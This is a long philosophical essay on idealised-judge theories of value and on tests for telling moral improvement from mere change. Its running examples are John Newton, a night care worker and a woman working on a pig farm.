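- If they can tell from David's present love of music, his good depends on his state of mind, although Railton wanted it to be independent of anyone's opinions. This answer also leaves out people who would love music but have never heard any.
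- If they can tell from what an informed David would love, the actual David may feel nothing for music and have no reason to go.

Railton has good replies to the first two points. David's temperament and nervous system could explain his informed desires even if no observer can yet give that explanation. And Railton needs David's good to be independent only of what David believes about it, not of his psychology. David can be wrong about whether the festival would cheer him up, just as he can be wrong about his blood pressure.

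The third point repeats Rosati's objection, and it is harder to answer. On Zhuang's reading, Railton seems to think it is a psychological fact that people become less inclined to act on a desire once they learn that their informed selves wouldn't support it. That is plausible for Lonnie, who wants to feel better anyway. Nobody in this debate has tested this claim on people whose informed selves would have quite different tastes.

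### Why improve the judge at all?

David Enoch (2005) asked why anyone who thinks a judge's approval *makes* things good should want the judge to be calm and well informed. People change the battery in a watch because there is a correct time for the watch to match. If the time were whatever the watch showed, a flat battery wouldn't matter. Moral realists can answer that a calm, well-informed judge is more likely to find the truth, but that answer isn't open to philosophers who deny that there is any independent truth to find.

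Philosophers who idealise the judge could instead say that whatever people now want is good for them, but hardly anyone believes this. Lonnie, for example, wants milk, which isn't good for him. Enoch thinks these philosophers idealise the judge because doing so gives the answers they already find plausible. He considers this a poor reason, since many different theories could give the same answers.

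Sobel (2009) gives the best reply in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, arguing that information matters because it makes a desire fit what the person would really get. A woman may long to marry her high-school sweetheart without knowing that they would make each other miserable, so the marriage she wants isn't the one she would get. Similarly, someone who wants to know which ice cream he likes best might rinse his mouth between flavours, make sure he is equally hungry each time and vary the order. These precautions let him learn what each flavour is like for him without assuming that one is really the best.

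Sobel adds that a philosopher who wanted to rig the results would be unlikely to choose a judge whose verdicts are so hard to discover. He also points out that Enoch exempts from his objection theories that openly revise the ordinary idea of value, and that several leading defenders of idealisation, including Railton, had presented their theories as revisions of this kind. Enoch replied in *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*, and the two did not settle the matter.

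Sobel's reply gives a good reason to inform the judge, at least about what is good for her. It is less clear that the reply supports the other items in the table, such as consistency or impartiality. The workmate could learn exactly what the lorry is like for the pigs and still care more about finishing early. Ice cream is an unusually easy case, because the person who judges it is the one who eats it.

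Smith's theory may explain impartiality better, and Ben-Moshe defends it against Enoch's charge. On Smith's account, people already want to deserve praise, and praise from someone who is biased or misinformed doesn't show that they deserve it, so they have their own reason to imagine a fairer judge. This reason applies only to people who want to deserve praise, but Smith thought the desire was part of human nature.

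### Which changes count?

Even if idealisation is worthwhile, someone has to decide what C includes. In *Dealing with Moral Multiplicity* (Center on Long-Term Risk, 2013), Brian Tomasik points out that every experience changes the brain. Most people would let the improved judge read moral philosophy and would not let anyone give her brain damage, but Tomasik asks whether to allow psychedelic mushrooms, poignant music and sweeping sermons. Someone could easily invent a rule to settle such cases, but one possible rule is "adopt view X", whatever X is. If the judge chooses between rules by consulting a further improved version of herself, she needs another rule for improving that version, and so on without end.

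The order in which people have experiences may also affect their moral views. Tomasik compares moral development to sledging on fresh snow, where the first tracks tend to catch later sledges. In his experience, hardly anyone over about 25 changes their moral views. The many older adults who changed their minds about gay rights suggest that he exaggerates, but views could still become harder to change with age.

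A small example shows how much this could matter. Suppose Nora rates eating meat on a scale from −1 (clearly wrong) to +1 (clearly fine), and she starts at 0. A week in a slaughterhouse pulls her towards −1, and a month with hill shepherds, who love their animals and would lose their home without them, pulls her towards +1. Each experience closes part of the gap between her current view and the end it pulls her towards. The table gives her view after the first experience and after the second.

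| Share of the gap closed, first and second time | Slaughterhouse first | Shepherds first |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2, then 1/2 | −0.5, then +0.25 | +0.5, then −0.25 |
| 1/2, then 1/3 | −0.5, then 0 | +0.5, then 0 |
| 1/2, then 1/4 | −0.5, then −0.125 | +0.5, then +0.125 |

In the last row, Nora is less open to changing her view by the time of the second experience. If she goes to the slaughterhouse first, she ends at −0.5 + 1/4 × (1 + 0.5) = −0.125. If she then brings her other opinions into line with this view and nothing disturbs it again, she settles on the view that eating meat is wrong. If she had met the shepherds first, she would have settled on the opposite view, with the same information and equally consistent opinions. In the top row, she is just as open the second time, so her final view leans towards the later experience instead.

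Order makes no difference in the middle row, where her original opinion and the two experiences have equal weight. A philosopher could require the improved judge to learn this way, but he would need a reason for adding this condition to C. It isn't obvious that Nora's opinion before either experience deserves as much weight as a week in a slaughterhouse. She also can't remove the effects of the first experience before the second, as the ice-cream taster does by rinsing, because the first may have changed how she hears an animal. Tomasik notes that artificial brains could be returned to their starting state, which would let each experience come first, but somebody would still have to combine the results.

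Tomasik expects several stable endpoints. Someone who studied philosophy would probably reach a different one from someone who studied biology or international relations. He suggests trying many starting points and ways of improving people to see which endpoints are most common. This could rule out some views as unstable. But how often each endpoint turned up would depend on which minds the experiment started with. Among arbitrary minds, those that wanted more suffering might be about as common as those that wanted less, but most minds that evolved in social groups would probably want less.

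The same questions arise for *coherent extrapolated volition*, which Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed in 2004 as a goal for a powerful artificial intelligence. The system would work out what people would want if they knew more and were closer to the people they wished they were, and would act on the wishes they shared. Tomasik objects that the result may not be unique, and that most animals couldn't take part because they can't discuss ethics.

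### A self the size of a galaxy

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith used to regard a theory of this type as his best guess about value, but he came to think that improved selves can't settle what a person should value. As an example, he imagines a version of himself with full information and a brain as big as a galaxy. This self wants to fill a world with intricate patterns of light bouncing between tiny mirrors. It can't explain the appeal to an ordinary human, and it admits that the patterns probably aren't conscious. The actual Carlsmith is more tempted to create a world of happy puppies, which his galactic self tells him would be a terrible mistake.

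Carlsmith looks for something that could determine whether the larger self has seen something precious or gone badly wrong. One candidate is facts about the world. Learning them can correct a person's mistakes about how to get what they want, but it can't settle how much a simple principle should count against a strong intuition, or whether it is better to judge when calm or when passionate. Carlsmith argues that if knowing some facts doesn't show a person what to want for its own sake, knowing all of them won't either.

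Another candidate is the person's present attitudes. She could say which improvements she trusts and leave out the others. But people are often torn about what kind of person they want to become, and they can be wrong about it. Someone might choose a way of reflecting that makes her present errors permanent.

That leaves the attitudes she would have after improving. To appeal to these, the theory must first specify which improvement she undergoes. Requiring that the improved person approve of how she changed doesn't help, because this test is too easy to pass. Someone brainwashed into valuing only paperclips would approve of the brainwashing, because she would judge it by the values it gave her.

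In a more ordinary example from Carlsmith, a novel contains no false statements or bad logic but reliably turns its readers into egoists. An altruist learns that it would convert her too. She now considers that change brainwashing, but after reading the novel she would consider it an insight. Knowing how she would react doesn't settle whether she should read it.

Defenders can hope that most sensible ways of improving a person lead to similar conclusions. Where they don't, defenders can accept some vagueness, as people do with the word "bald". Carlsmith grants that this reply handles many cases. Hardly any of his plausible improved selves would want to torture cats or spend their lives eating bricks, so he has good reason to think that doing either would be a mistake. He is also happy to take advice from improved selves, and denies only that their judgements are final.

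One of Carlsmith's friends was distressed that his ideal self might turn out like Voldemort, the villain of the Harry Potter books. Carlsmith replied that the friend could reject that self, because how he would turn out is one more fact, and he must still decide how to respond to it. In Carlsmith's view, people partly create their values by making such choices. One objection is that a choice guided by no standard is arbitrary. Carlsmith thinks creative choices differ from picking at random, but admits that he hasn't worked out how.

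### Shorter distances

A more cautious approach is to improve the judge a little at a time and let each version decide how to produce the next. Carlsmith considers it reasonable to defer to this process. It would protect Nora from a sudden leap to a galactic self, but a long series of small, welcome steps could still turn her into someone she would now find appalling.

Bostrom (2022), in *Base Camp for Mt. Ethics*, distinguishes short and long "extrapolation distances". He thinks a society's moral norms are the rules its members would enforce if someone slightly improved their reactions, which is a short distance. Suppose Nora's neighbours condemn her for stealing a sheep that she bought. Their condemnation rests on a simple error, so she hasn't broken a norm. The short distance is useful because she can correct the error by showing them the receipt. Perhaps they would forgive even a real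 theft if they became far cleverer and reflected for a million years, but Nora can't usually bring that about. As Bostrom says, she would still get a bucket of filth over her head for the theft.

This is good advice for predicting blame, but a short extrapolation is a poor guide to a society's deepest mistakes. Slaveholders with slightly better information might still approve of slavery. Bostrom allows for a "higher morality", by which a dissenter could be right even if a slightly improved version of her community would still disagree with her.

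Muehlhauser (2017), in *2017 Report on Consciousness and Moral Patienthood*, used an ideal judge much further removed from his actual self to help a charitable funder decide which kinds of animal deserve moral concern. He treats his moral judgements as forecasts of what he would value if he knew more and had heard more arguments. In the "extreme effort" version of the process, he imagines a large population of copies of himself who learn many facts, consider many arguments, have various other experiences and then advise him together.

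He uses his present intuitions as evidence about what the copies would say, but trusts some more than others. For instance, he discounts his disgust at spiders because he doesn't endorse it when he thinks about it. He also asks how he would feel about a practice if he had been born in another century or were more prone to depression, and he looks at how his values have changed as he has learned more. He expects his readers' improved selves to agree on some values but by no means all. He rarely carries out the whole process, and for the judgements in the report he used only a small part of it.

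Nobody can check a forecast about imaginary copies, so Muehlhauser also tries to predict what he will think about particular cases in two months' time. Checking these predictions shows how well he forecasts his own opinions, but not whether those opinions are getting better. For example, a new worker on the pig farm might correctly predict that in two months he will have stopped minding the noise.

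## Telling an improvement from a mere change

After a change in vantage point, people judge both their old view and their new one from the new vantage point, so the new view looks better to them whether the change improved or corrupted them. For example, a farm worker who has stopped minding the noise will probably think he used to be squeamish, while one who has started to mind it will think he used to be callous.

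John Newton captained slave ships without thinking it wrong, and later came to condemn the trade. Joan, an invented character who works nights in a care home, thought in her first months that it was wrong to leave a resident ringing the bell. Two years later she thinks that residents who ring a lot can wait until morning, and that she used to be soft. Newton's change looks good and Joan's looks bad, but both would say that they had learned something. A useful test should favour his change over hers without assuming from the start that slavery is wrong or that Joan should answer the bells.

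### People who have tried both

Sceptics argue that if we had been born in another century, we would have been just as sure of its values as we are of ours. Sauer (2025), in *Trust the Process*, replies with a test he takes from Mill, which is to see which of two options people prefer once they have tried both. He knows of no society that gave up slavery and later wanted it back. He compares many moral disagreements to a person who has tried crystal meth warning someone who is about to try it.

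France is a counterexample, since it abolished slavery in its colonies in 1794 and Napoleon restored it in 1802. But the former slaves fought against its return. In another reply, when someone says that "they" used to think slavery was fine, Sauer asks who "they" were, since the enslaved people plainly did not. The test works better if it counts everyone who has lived with a practice, whatever their position.

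Without that amendment, Joan passes as easily as Newton. She has tried both ways of working and prefers the second, as people who change their minds usually do. Sauer's drug user is a credible judge because he gave the drug up, but an addict who remembers life before the drug has also tried both. Taylor (1992) makes a related complaint about Mill's judges in *Explanation and Practical Reason*. Even a preference someone can't help having doesn't show that its object is worth wanting, just as a smoker's inability to stop doesn't show that he ought to smoke.

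Joan's change fails the amended test, because the residents have also lived with both of her ways of working and can say which they prefer. But that result depends on giving the residents a vote, and somebody has to decide who gets one. Experience of both conditions isn't enough, since burglars have lived with and without locks and nobody consults them about locks.

### Finding a mistake in the old view

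Charles Taylor tests for improvement by examining the step from one view to the next. He thinks it is hopeless to argue people into a moral principle they clearly and wholeheartedly reject, but that few people reject one so completely. Even the Nazis did not openly reject the ban on killing people. They made excuses, such as that their victims were not fully human or were a mortal danger, and excuses can be shown to be false. Taylor therefore recommends starting from what the other person already accepts and showing that the move from view X to view Y is a gain. Such an argument shows only that Y is better than X, not that Y is correct, and somebody may later find a view better than both.

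A change is most clearly an improvement when it gets rid of a mistake. Taylor imagines Joe, who resents Anne and assumes that nobody can love and resent the same person, so he isn't sure whether he loves her. Once he sees that people can do both, he is sure that he does. Pete, another of Taylor's examples, screams at his parents and bullies the younger children because he half-believes that the family owes the eldest more. When he puts this belief into words, he finds that he doesn't accept it and thinks his behaviour was unjustified. Neither needs an independent standard for love or family life to know that the change in his view is an improvement.

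Newton's change looks similar. He was a Christian when he commanded slave ships, so he already believed that he should treat others as he would want them to treat him. He later wrote that custom, example and interest had blinded him. By his account, then, he began applying a principle he already held to people he had ignored.

Joan can tell the same kind of story. She says she used to confuse ringing with needing help and can now tell them apart. Someone could check this against the home's records. If the records show that a fifth of the residents she left ringing were in pain or had fallen, she has acquired a new confusion rather than cleared one up. Taylor's test is therefore only as reliable as the evidence that the supposed error was an error, and a person's own description of her change is poor evidence of that.

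### Explaining the other side

Taylor also looks at how well each view explains the other. Followers of Aristotle held that nothing moves unless something keeps moving it, and they struggled to say what pushes a cannonball after it leaves the cannon. Galileo held that a moving body needs no push to keep going, which solves the problem and explains why the Aristotelians had difficulty with it. They had no comparable explanation of his view, and they could not easily explain why the new science gave people so much power over nature, since they had assumed that practical tinkering would never achieve much.

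Something like this is possible in morality. Newton recalled that even as a captain he had felt like a gaoler and had prayed for a more humane occupation. He had no good explanation for this unease at the time, because he thought his trade was respectable, but when he was older he could explain it easily. Joan's behaviour is odd in a similar way. She answers the bells quickly whenever a resident's family is visiting, though she would have no need to hurry if the ringing really didn't matter. Her younger self could have told her at once why she hurries.

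But people can nearly always find an explanation for a view they reject. The young captain might have said that old men turn sentimental, and Joan says that new staff are naive. To compare such explanations, we have to test them. If Joan's sympathy for the residents comes back after a fortnight's holiday and disappears again after three short-staffed nights, tiredness explains her new view better than insight does.

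Some changes may be too deep for this comparison. Faulkner (2019), in *The Nature and Rationality of Conversion*, argues that a convert's new way of thinking leads her to judgements that she could neither have seen nor reached by reasoning from her old one. That fits Taylor's pattern as long as she can still make sense of her old self. Faulkner adds that sometimes she can't, and then neither view can explain the other.

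Levy, in *Charles Taylor on overcoming incommensurability*, objects that all the results of Taylor's argument about transitions are compatible with thoroughgoing relativism. He adds that even a successful argument wouldn't show that someone who kept the old view was irrational. The cannonball lands in the same place whatever anyone believes about motion, but nothing comparable settles how much a resident's distress matters. Joan's hurrying on visiting days shows that she is inconsistent, but she could fix that by ignoring the bells on those days too.

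Taylor's argument is still quite effective against people who rely on excuses, as he thinks most defenders of bad practices do. His example is men who accepted that women were human beings and owed equal respect in principle, but said that unfortunately women were too weak or too poorly endowed for public life. Those claims failed when women were allowed to try. He accepts that some disputes between very different cultures may have no rational solution.

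### Learning where a view came from

Finding out what caused a view can undermine it. The philosopher Richard Joyce imagines a pill that makes people believe Napoleon lost the battle of Waterloo. If you learn that someone slipped you this pill, you should suspend the belief until you find better evidence, even though Napoleon did lose. Philosophers call this a *debunking* argument.

Suppose somebody tells Joan that her view of the bells came from short staffing, tiredness and a wish to impress the older staff. She might keep her view anyway, but so might a brainwashed person, so we can't just ask whether she keeps it. It is better to ask whether the same causes would have produced the view even if it had been false. In Joan's case they would, because three people looking after forty residents would come to think that most bells could wait, however many of the residents were in pain.

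Newton's earlier view does badly on this question too, since profit and custom would have made the trade seem acceptable however cruel it was. His later view does better. It came partly from his memories of what happened on the ships, which would have been different if the captives had been willing passengers. But by 1788 he also had friends in the abolition movement, who might have persuaded him even if they had been wrong.

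Debunking has two limits. It removes one support for a view without showing that the view is false, so Joan could still be right about the bells if she had other evidence. It can also easily undermine too many views. The philosopher G. A. Cohen noticed that he accepted a distinction he had learned as a student at Oxford and would probably have rejected if he had gone to Harvard. Almost everybody's moral views similarly depend on where they grew up, and anyone who gave up every such view would have hardly any left. Debunking is therefore most useful for comparing two views when one has a much worse history.

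### Several routes to one conclusion

We can also ask whether people arrive at the same view by different routes. Suppose the question is whether some practice is wrong, and we begin with no idea. Three routes, say religious reflection, first-hand experience and philosophical argument, each lead to the right answer 70% of the time, and they are independent. If all three lead to "wrong", the probability that the practice is wrong is

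0.7³ / (0.7³ + 0.3³) = 0.343 / 0.370 ≈ 93%.

If everyone on the three routes had listened to the same preacher, their agreement would count as one result, and the probability would stay at 70%. If each route led to the right answer only 40% of the time, the agreement would lower the probability to about 23%.

Newton's later view had this kind of support. Enslaved people reached it from experience, Quakers from religion and some philosophers from arguments about liberty, though these groups also read and influenced one another. Night staff in a hundred care homes may agree with Joan, but they all reached their view through the same tiredness. If a daughter who visits, a doctor who treats the bedsores and a retired night worker all disagreed with Joan, that would count heavily against her view, because they are more independent of one another.

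Some philosophers take convergence as evidence that there are moral truths. Albersmeier (2022), in *The Concept of Moral Progress*, describes Michael Huemer's argument that many societies have moved towards liberal values because people are discovering such truths, which he considers the best explanation. Opponents explain the movement in other ways and can point to less attractive examples of convergence. Societies with little contact have agreed that wives should obey their husbands, most likely because men ran all of them. Agreement supports a view only if the people who agree don't share a reason to be mistaken about it.

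### Solving problems and continuing to learn

The tests so far compare two views, but Jaeggi (2025), in *Précis*, proposes to judge a change by how it happens instead of where it leads. She thinks societies progress by solving problems in a way that adds to their experience, and regress when something blocks this learning. If she woke up one morning able to fly, she says, it would be odd to congratulate her on her progress in flying, because she wouldn't have learned anything.

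Jaeggi is mainly concerned with "second-order" problems, which affect a society's ability to deal with its other problems. Drought and hunger are first-order problems. If droughts come regularly and a farming society still builds no grain stores, something in its institutions or beliefs is preventing it from responding, and that is a second-order problem. A society makes progress when it has "learned to learn". On this account, we needn't know what a good society looks like to recognise progress, just as the inventor of the wheel didn't need to imagine racing cars.

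This test works well in Joan's case. Ignoring the bells solves the first-order problem of too few staff, but it also stops her from finding out who is in pain, so she becomes less able to notice her mistakes. Newton's change made him notice a good deal of suffering he had learned to overlook, and his pamphlet brought it to other people's attention.

Sauer objects that learning is neither necessary nor sufficient for progress. At the Wannsee conference in 1942, senior Nazi officials drew on experience to solve the problem of how to murder millions of people. And when a country allows gay couples to marry, Sauer argues, it gives more people access to an existing solution without getting better at solving problems. He makes the same claim about banning thalidomide, a drug that caused severe birth defects. But several countries responded to that disaster with stricter rules for testing new drugs,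 which looks very much like learning to learn.

Jaeggi can reply that getting something to function isn't enough, and that the men at Wannsee had closed themselves off from most of what their victims could have taught them. This is true, but it relies on the judgement that a society ought to learn from the victims' experience. A committed Nazi would say that he had learned all he needed to know about them. Her criterion therefore seems to need some moral content, at least a view about whose experience counts.

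Sauer suspects that philosophers prefer purely procedural tests because they are afraid of calling other societies backward. Jaeggi does worry about this, since colonial powers used such language to justify violence, and she stresses that there may be many paths of progress. Sauer answers that any standard will leave some societies looking worse than others, but this doesn't entitle anyone to invade them.

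Sauer also points out that a person who stops taking crystal meth is better off even if somebody locked them up to make them stop. This seems right about the person's life, but it leaves open whether their judgement has improved. Albersmeier distinguishes moral progress by agents from improvements in the world that don't come from those agents. If a navy stops a captain from trading in slaves, the world is better, but the captain's views may not have changed. Jaeggi's criterion is more useful for judging whether the captain has improved, while Sauer's objections are strongest when the question is whether the world has.

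### Reasons a person can reach

If good changes often come from experience and habit, it matters whether a change can be rational when no argument produced it. In *Internal and External Reasons* (1979), Bernard Williams argued that a person has a reason to do something only if sound deliberation from motives she already has could lead her to decide to do it. These motives include loyalties, projects and patterns of feeling as well as desires. A motive that rests on a false belief doesn't give her a reason. For example, a man who wants a gin and tonic has no reason to drink from a bottle of petrol that he believes is gin.

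Williams's main example is Owen Wingrave, from a story by Henry James. Owen's family insist that he has a reason to join the army because all his male ancestors were soldiers. Owen hates everything about military life, and however clearly he reasoned from his own motives, he would not decide to enlist. His family might move him with a stirring speech, but then he would not have changed his mind by deliberating correctly. Williams concludes that when people claim someone has a reason he could not reach by deliberating from his own motives, the claim is false, confused or a bluff, though they can still call him selfish or cruel.

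On this view, Nora may have had a reason to object to the pig farm before she worked there. She already loved her dog and hated cruelty, and Williams counts imagination as part of deliberation, so working there may have taught her what she would have learned at home by imagining it properly. He thought there was no sharp line between reasoning, inspiration and conversion. Her workmate, though, has no reason to mind the screaming if nothing he cares about could lead him to object to it.

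In *Might There Be External Reasons?* (1995), John McDowell resists an implication of Williams's view, that ethical reasons exist only for people whose motives they can connect with. McDowell agrees that a man who comes to believe he has such a reason must come to see the matter correctly, but denies that the man must get there by deliberating from his earlier motives. Something more like a conversion might bring about the change. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* classes this as the view that a person's reasons depend on what would motivate her if she were ideally virtuous.

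Faulkner illustrates the gap with a merchant in *The Brothers Karamazov*. An officer regularly lends the merchant army money, and the merchant always returns it along with a present. When the officer is about to lose his command, the merchant keeps the last 4,500 roubles and denies ever receiving anything. If the merchant saw the officer as a business contact while the officer thought they were friends, the merchant can't reach the officer's view by calculating his own interests more carefully. On McDowell's account, he would have to start seeing the loan differently, and then keeping the money would no longer tempt him.

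McDowell's reply allows for improvements that argument can't produce, but it doesn't help us recognise them. Joan could also describe her change as a conversion, after which she sees the bells for what they are. McDowell would rightly answer that she doesn't see them correctly, but we knew that without his theory. Williams has the opposite problem, because he explains clearly how a person can reach a reason but has to accept that some cruel people have no reason to stop.

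### Working towards a value

Most people come to care about something new gradually, rather than by deducing it from their old values or converting suddenly. Callard (2018), in *The Problem of Self-Creation*, calls this gradual process *aspiration*. Suppose Nora suspects that people who work with rescued animals see something in the animals that she doesn't, so she volunteers at a sanctuary on Saturdays. At first she goes partly because of this suspicion and partly because she likes being outdoors, and she has to make herself pay attention. Callard calls her reason *proleptic* because one side of it appeals to Nora as she is now, while the other is something she will fully understand only if she becomes the person she is trying to be.

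Callard responds to a dilemma she adapts from the philosopher Galen Strawson. Either Nora's new value follows from her old ones, in which case she hasn't created anything new in herself, or it doesn't, in which case the change isn't her own doing. Callard answers that the later self sets the standard. Nora's early attempts to care about the animals succeed or fail by how well they match the understanding she is working towards, just as a beginner's attempts at French succeed or fail by the standard of French she can't yet speak. Causation still runs forwards in time, because Nora's present desires and actions produce the later self. Parents and teachers can help, but normally she has to take part.

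Of the three accounts, this one best explains how someone can deliberately change her own values for a reason, but it is less helpful on whether she should. Joan might have worked hard to become as tough as an older colleague she admired, making herself sit still while the bells rang. The change would have been her own achievement, but she would still have been ignoring residents who rang for help.

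### Should philosophy have the last word?

Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about philosophy, doubts that we can trust any of these other routes. He thinks real moral progress consists in using careful philosophical reasoning to work out what our values should be, and he asks how we could know that a change that came about in some other way was for the better. He suspects that most such changes come from people competing for status, which exaggerates arbitrary parts of what humans care about.

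Dai's question is a good one, and the history of manners and fashions gives it some force. But it concerns how we can know that a change was an improvement, not what caused it. We can use reasoning to assess a change that reasoning didn't cause. Newton's career at sea ended in 1754 because of an illness, which contained no argument, but somebody could still examine his later view with all the care that Dai wants.

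It is doubtful whether reasoning alone can tell an improvement in moral judgement from a mere change. Every moral argument has premises, and people accept many of them because they seem right. In *Virtue and Reason* (1979), McDowell argues that a kind person has a reliable sensitivity to what situations require, and that this sensitivity amounts to knowledge. On this view, someone without it could reason faultlessly and still miss what mattered. Aristotle thought the same about students who had been badly brought up. Even trained philosophers judge trolley cases differently depending on the order in which they see them.

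Dai could reply that we discovered the order effects, and the unreliability of much else, by careful investigation. Even if careful reasoning starts from flawed intuitions, it may still be the best way to find the flaws. This is plausible, but it supports only the weaker claim that we need reasoning to check a change. That reasoning has to use judgements that came from experience and habit, and a person who distrusted all of them would have nothing to reason with.

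Another critic objects that moral questions are too vague to have right answers, so nobody could make progress on them by any method. To remove the vagueness, the critic argues, people would have to define "should", then agree on what makes a definition good, and so on without end. Dai thinks this view is plausible but far from certain, and adds that finding out whether it is true would also take careful philosophy.

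### Manipulation, drugs and coercion

Ammann, who studies how people's values change, suggests asking whether a person acquired a new value in a *legitimate* way, and setting aside whether the value is good. In one of her examples, Daniel finds jazz boring but suspects that he is missing something. He goes to concerts and listens closely for weeks until he loves it. Elsa joins a cult that venerates jazz and uses drugs and psychological pressure to make its members love it. They end up with the same taste, but most people would object only to what happened to Elsa. Ammann's explanation is that Daniel directed the change himself and could have slowed, stopped or reversed it at any point.

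Many cases fall in between. Finley, her third example, becomes obsessed with jazz after a video site's recommendation system keeps suggesting it. Nobody forced Finley to watch, but the company designed the system to make money, and such systems can encourage compulsive use.

The distinction helps with drugs because it doesn't treat every case alike. A volunteer who takes psilocybin in a trial has agreed to it and knows what she has taken. She can't stop the effects once they begin, but she can spend the following months deciding what to make of the experience. Someone who secretly puts the drug in her tea takes away her choice about whether to take it, even if she becomes kinder. Brain damage leaves a person little chance to correct the change, because it may impair the abilities she would use to notice it.

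A legitimate change isn't always an improvement. Daniel might have taught himself to love bullfighting by the same patient method. Ammann's criterion can also rule out improvements. She accepts that it would forbid pressing a button that made everyone in the world peaceful, unless the process let people back out, but she thinks that giving up the criterion would risk much worse. One of her readers suggests that some good changes can't allow people to turn back halfway, like a hanging bridge on which it is dangerous to stop. Ammann sees the appeal of this but worries about who decides that such a change is worth making.

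Childhood is the hardest case. Children don't choose the habits their parents teach them and can't easily undo them, yet nobody thinks all upbringing is illegitimate. Ammann treats self-direction as a starting point and says her account needs more work on parenting and education. One possible addition is that parents should leave their children able to question what they were taught.

Joan's change falls in between as well. Nobody manipulated her, and she could have asked for a transfer. But she never decided to become indifferent, and she became less likely to notice her indifference with each month. She resembles the participants who told slightly bigger lies each time they advised a partner about a jar of pennies.

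### Taking someone else's word

Sometimes the person who has to judge lacks an experience that others have had. Acquiring it may be impossible, or may change her in ways she can't undo, so she may do better to believe someone who has had it.

We have good reason to defer to people about what their experiences are like. A healthy young care worker should believe a resident who says that waiting an hour for the toilet is humiliating. People on the receiving end of a practice also notice effects that others have an interest in overlooking, so it makes sense to defer to them about those effects too.

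Deferring to others about what is right is more controversial. The philosopher Alison Hills describes Eleanor, who enjoys meat, realises that eating it raises a moral question, and simply accepts a reliable friend's word that it is wrong. Hills thinks something is missing even if the friend is right, because Eleanor doesn't understand why eating meat is wrong and won't know what to think about leather or eggs. Williams similarly treats acting on a trusted authority's word as a secondary case, which depends on the authority knowing of some specific reason. But understanding takes time, and it would presumably be better for the animals if Eleanor stopped eating meat in the meantime.

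A more serious objection is that experience can spoil judgement as well as inform it. Joan has more experience of night work than anyone else in the building, and a slave captain knew far more about slave ships than the Quakers who petitioned Parliament, but each had something to gain from their view of the work. Whether to defer to an experienced person depends partly on what she stands to gain, whether others with the same experience agree, and whether she is reporting a fact or deciding how much it matters.

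A new night worker should take Joan's word about which residents are likely to fall. If Joan also tells her that the ringing doesn't mean anything, the worker should go and ask the person who is ringing.
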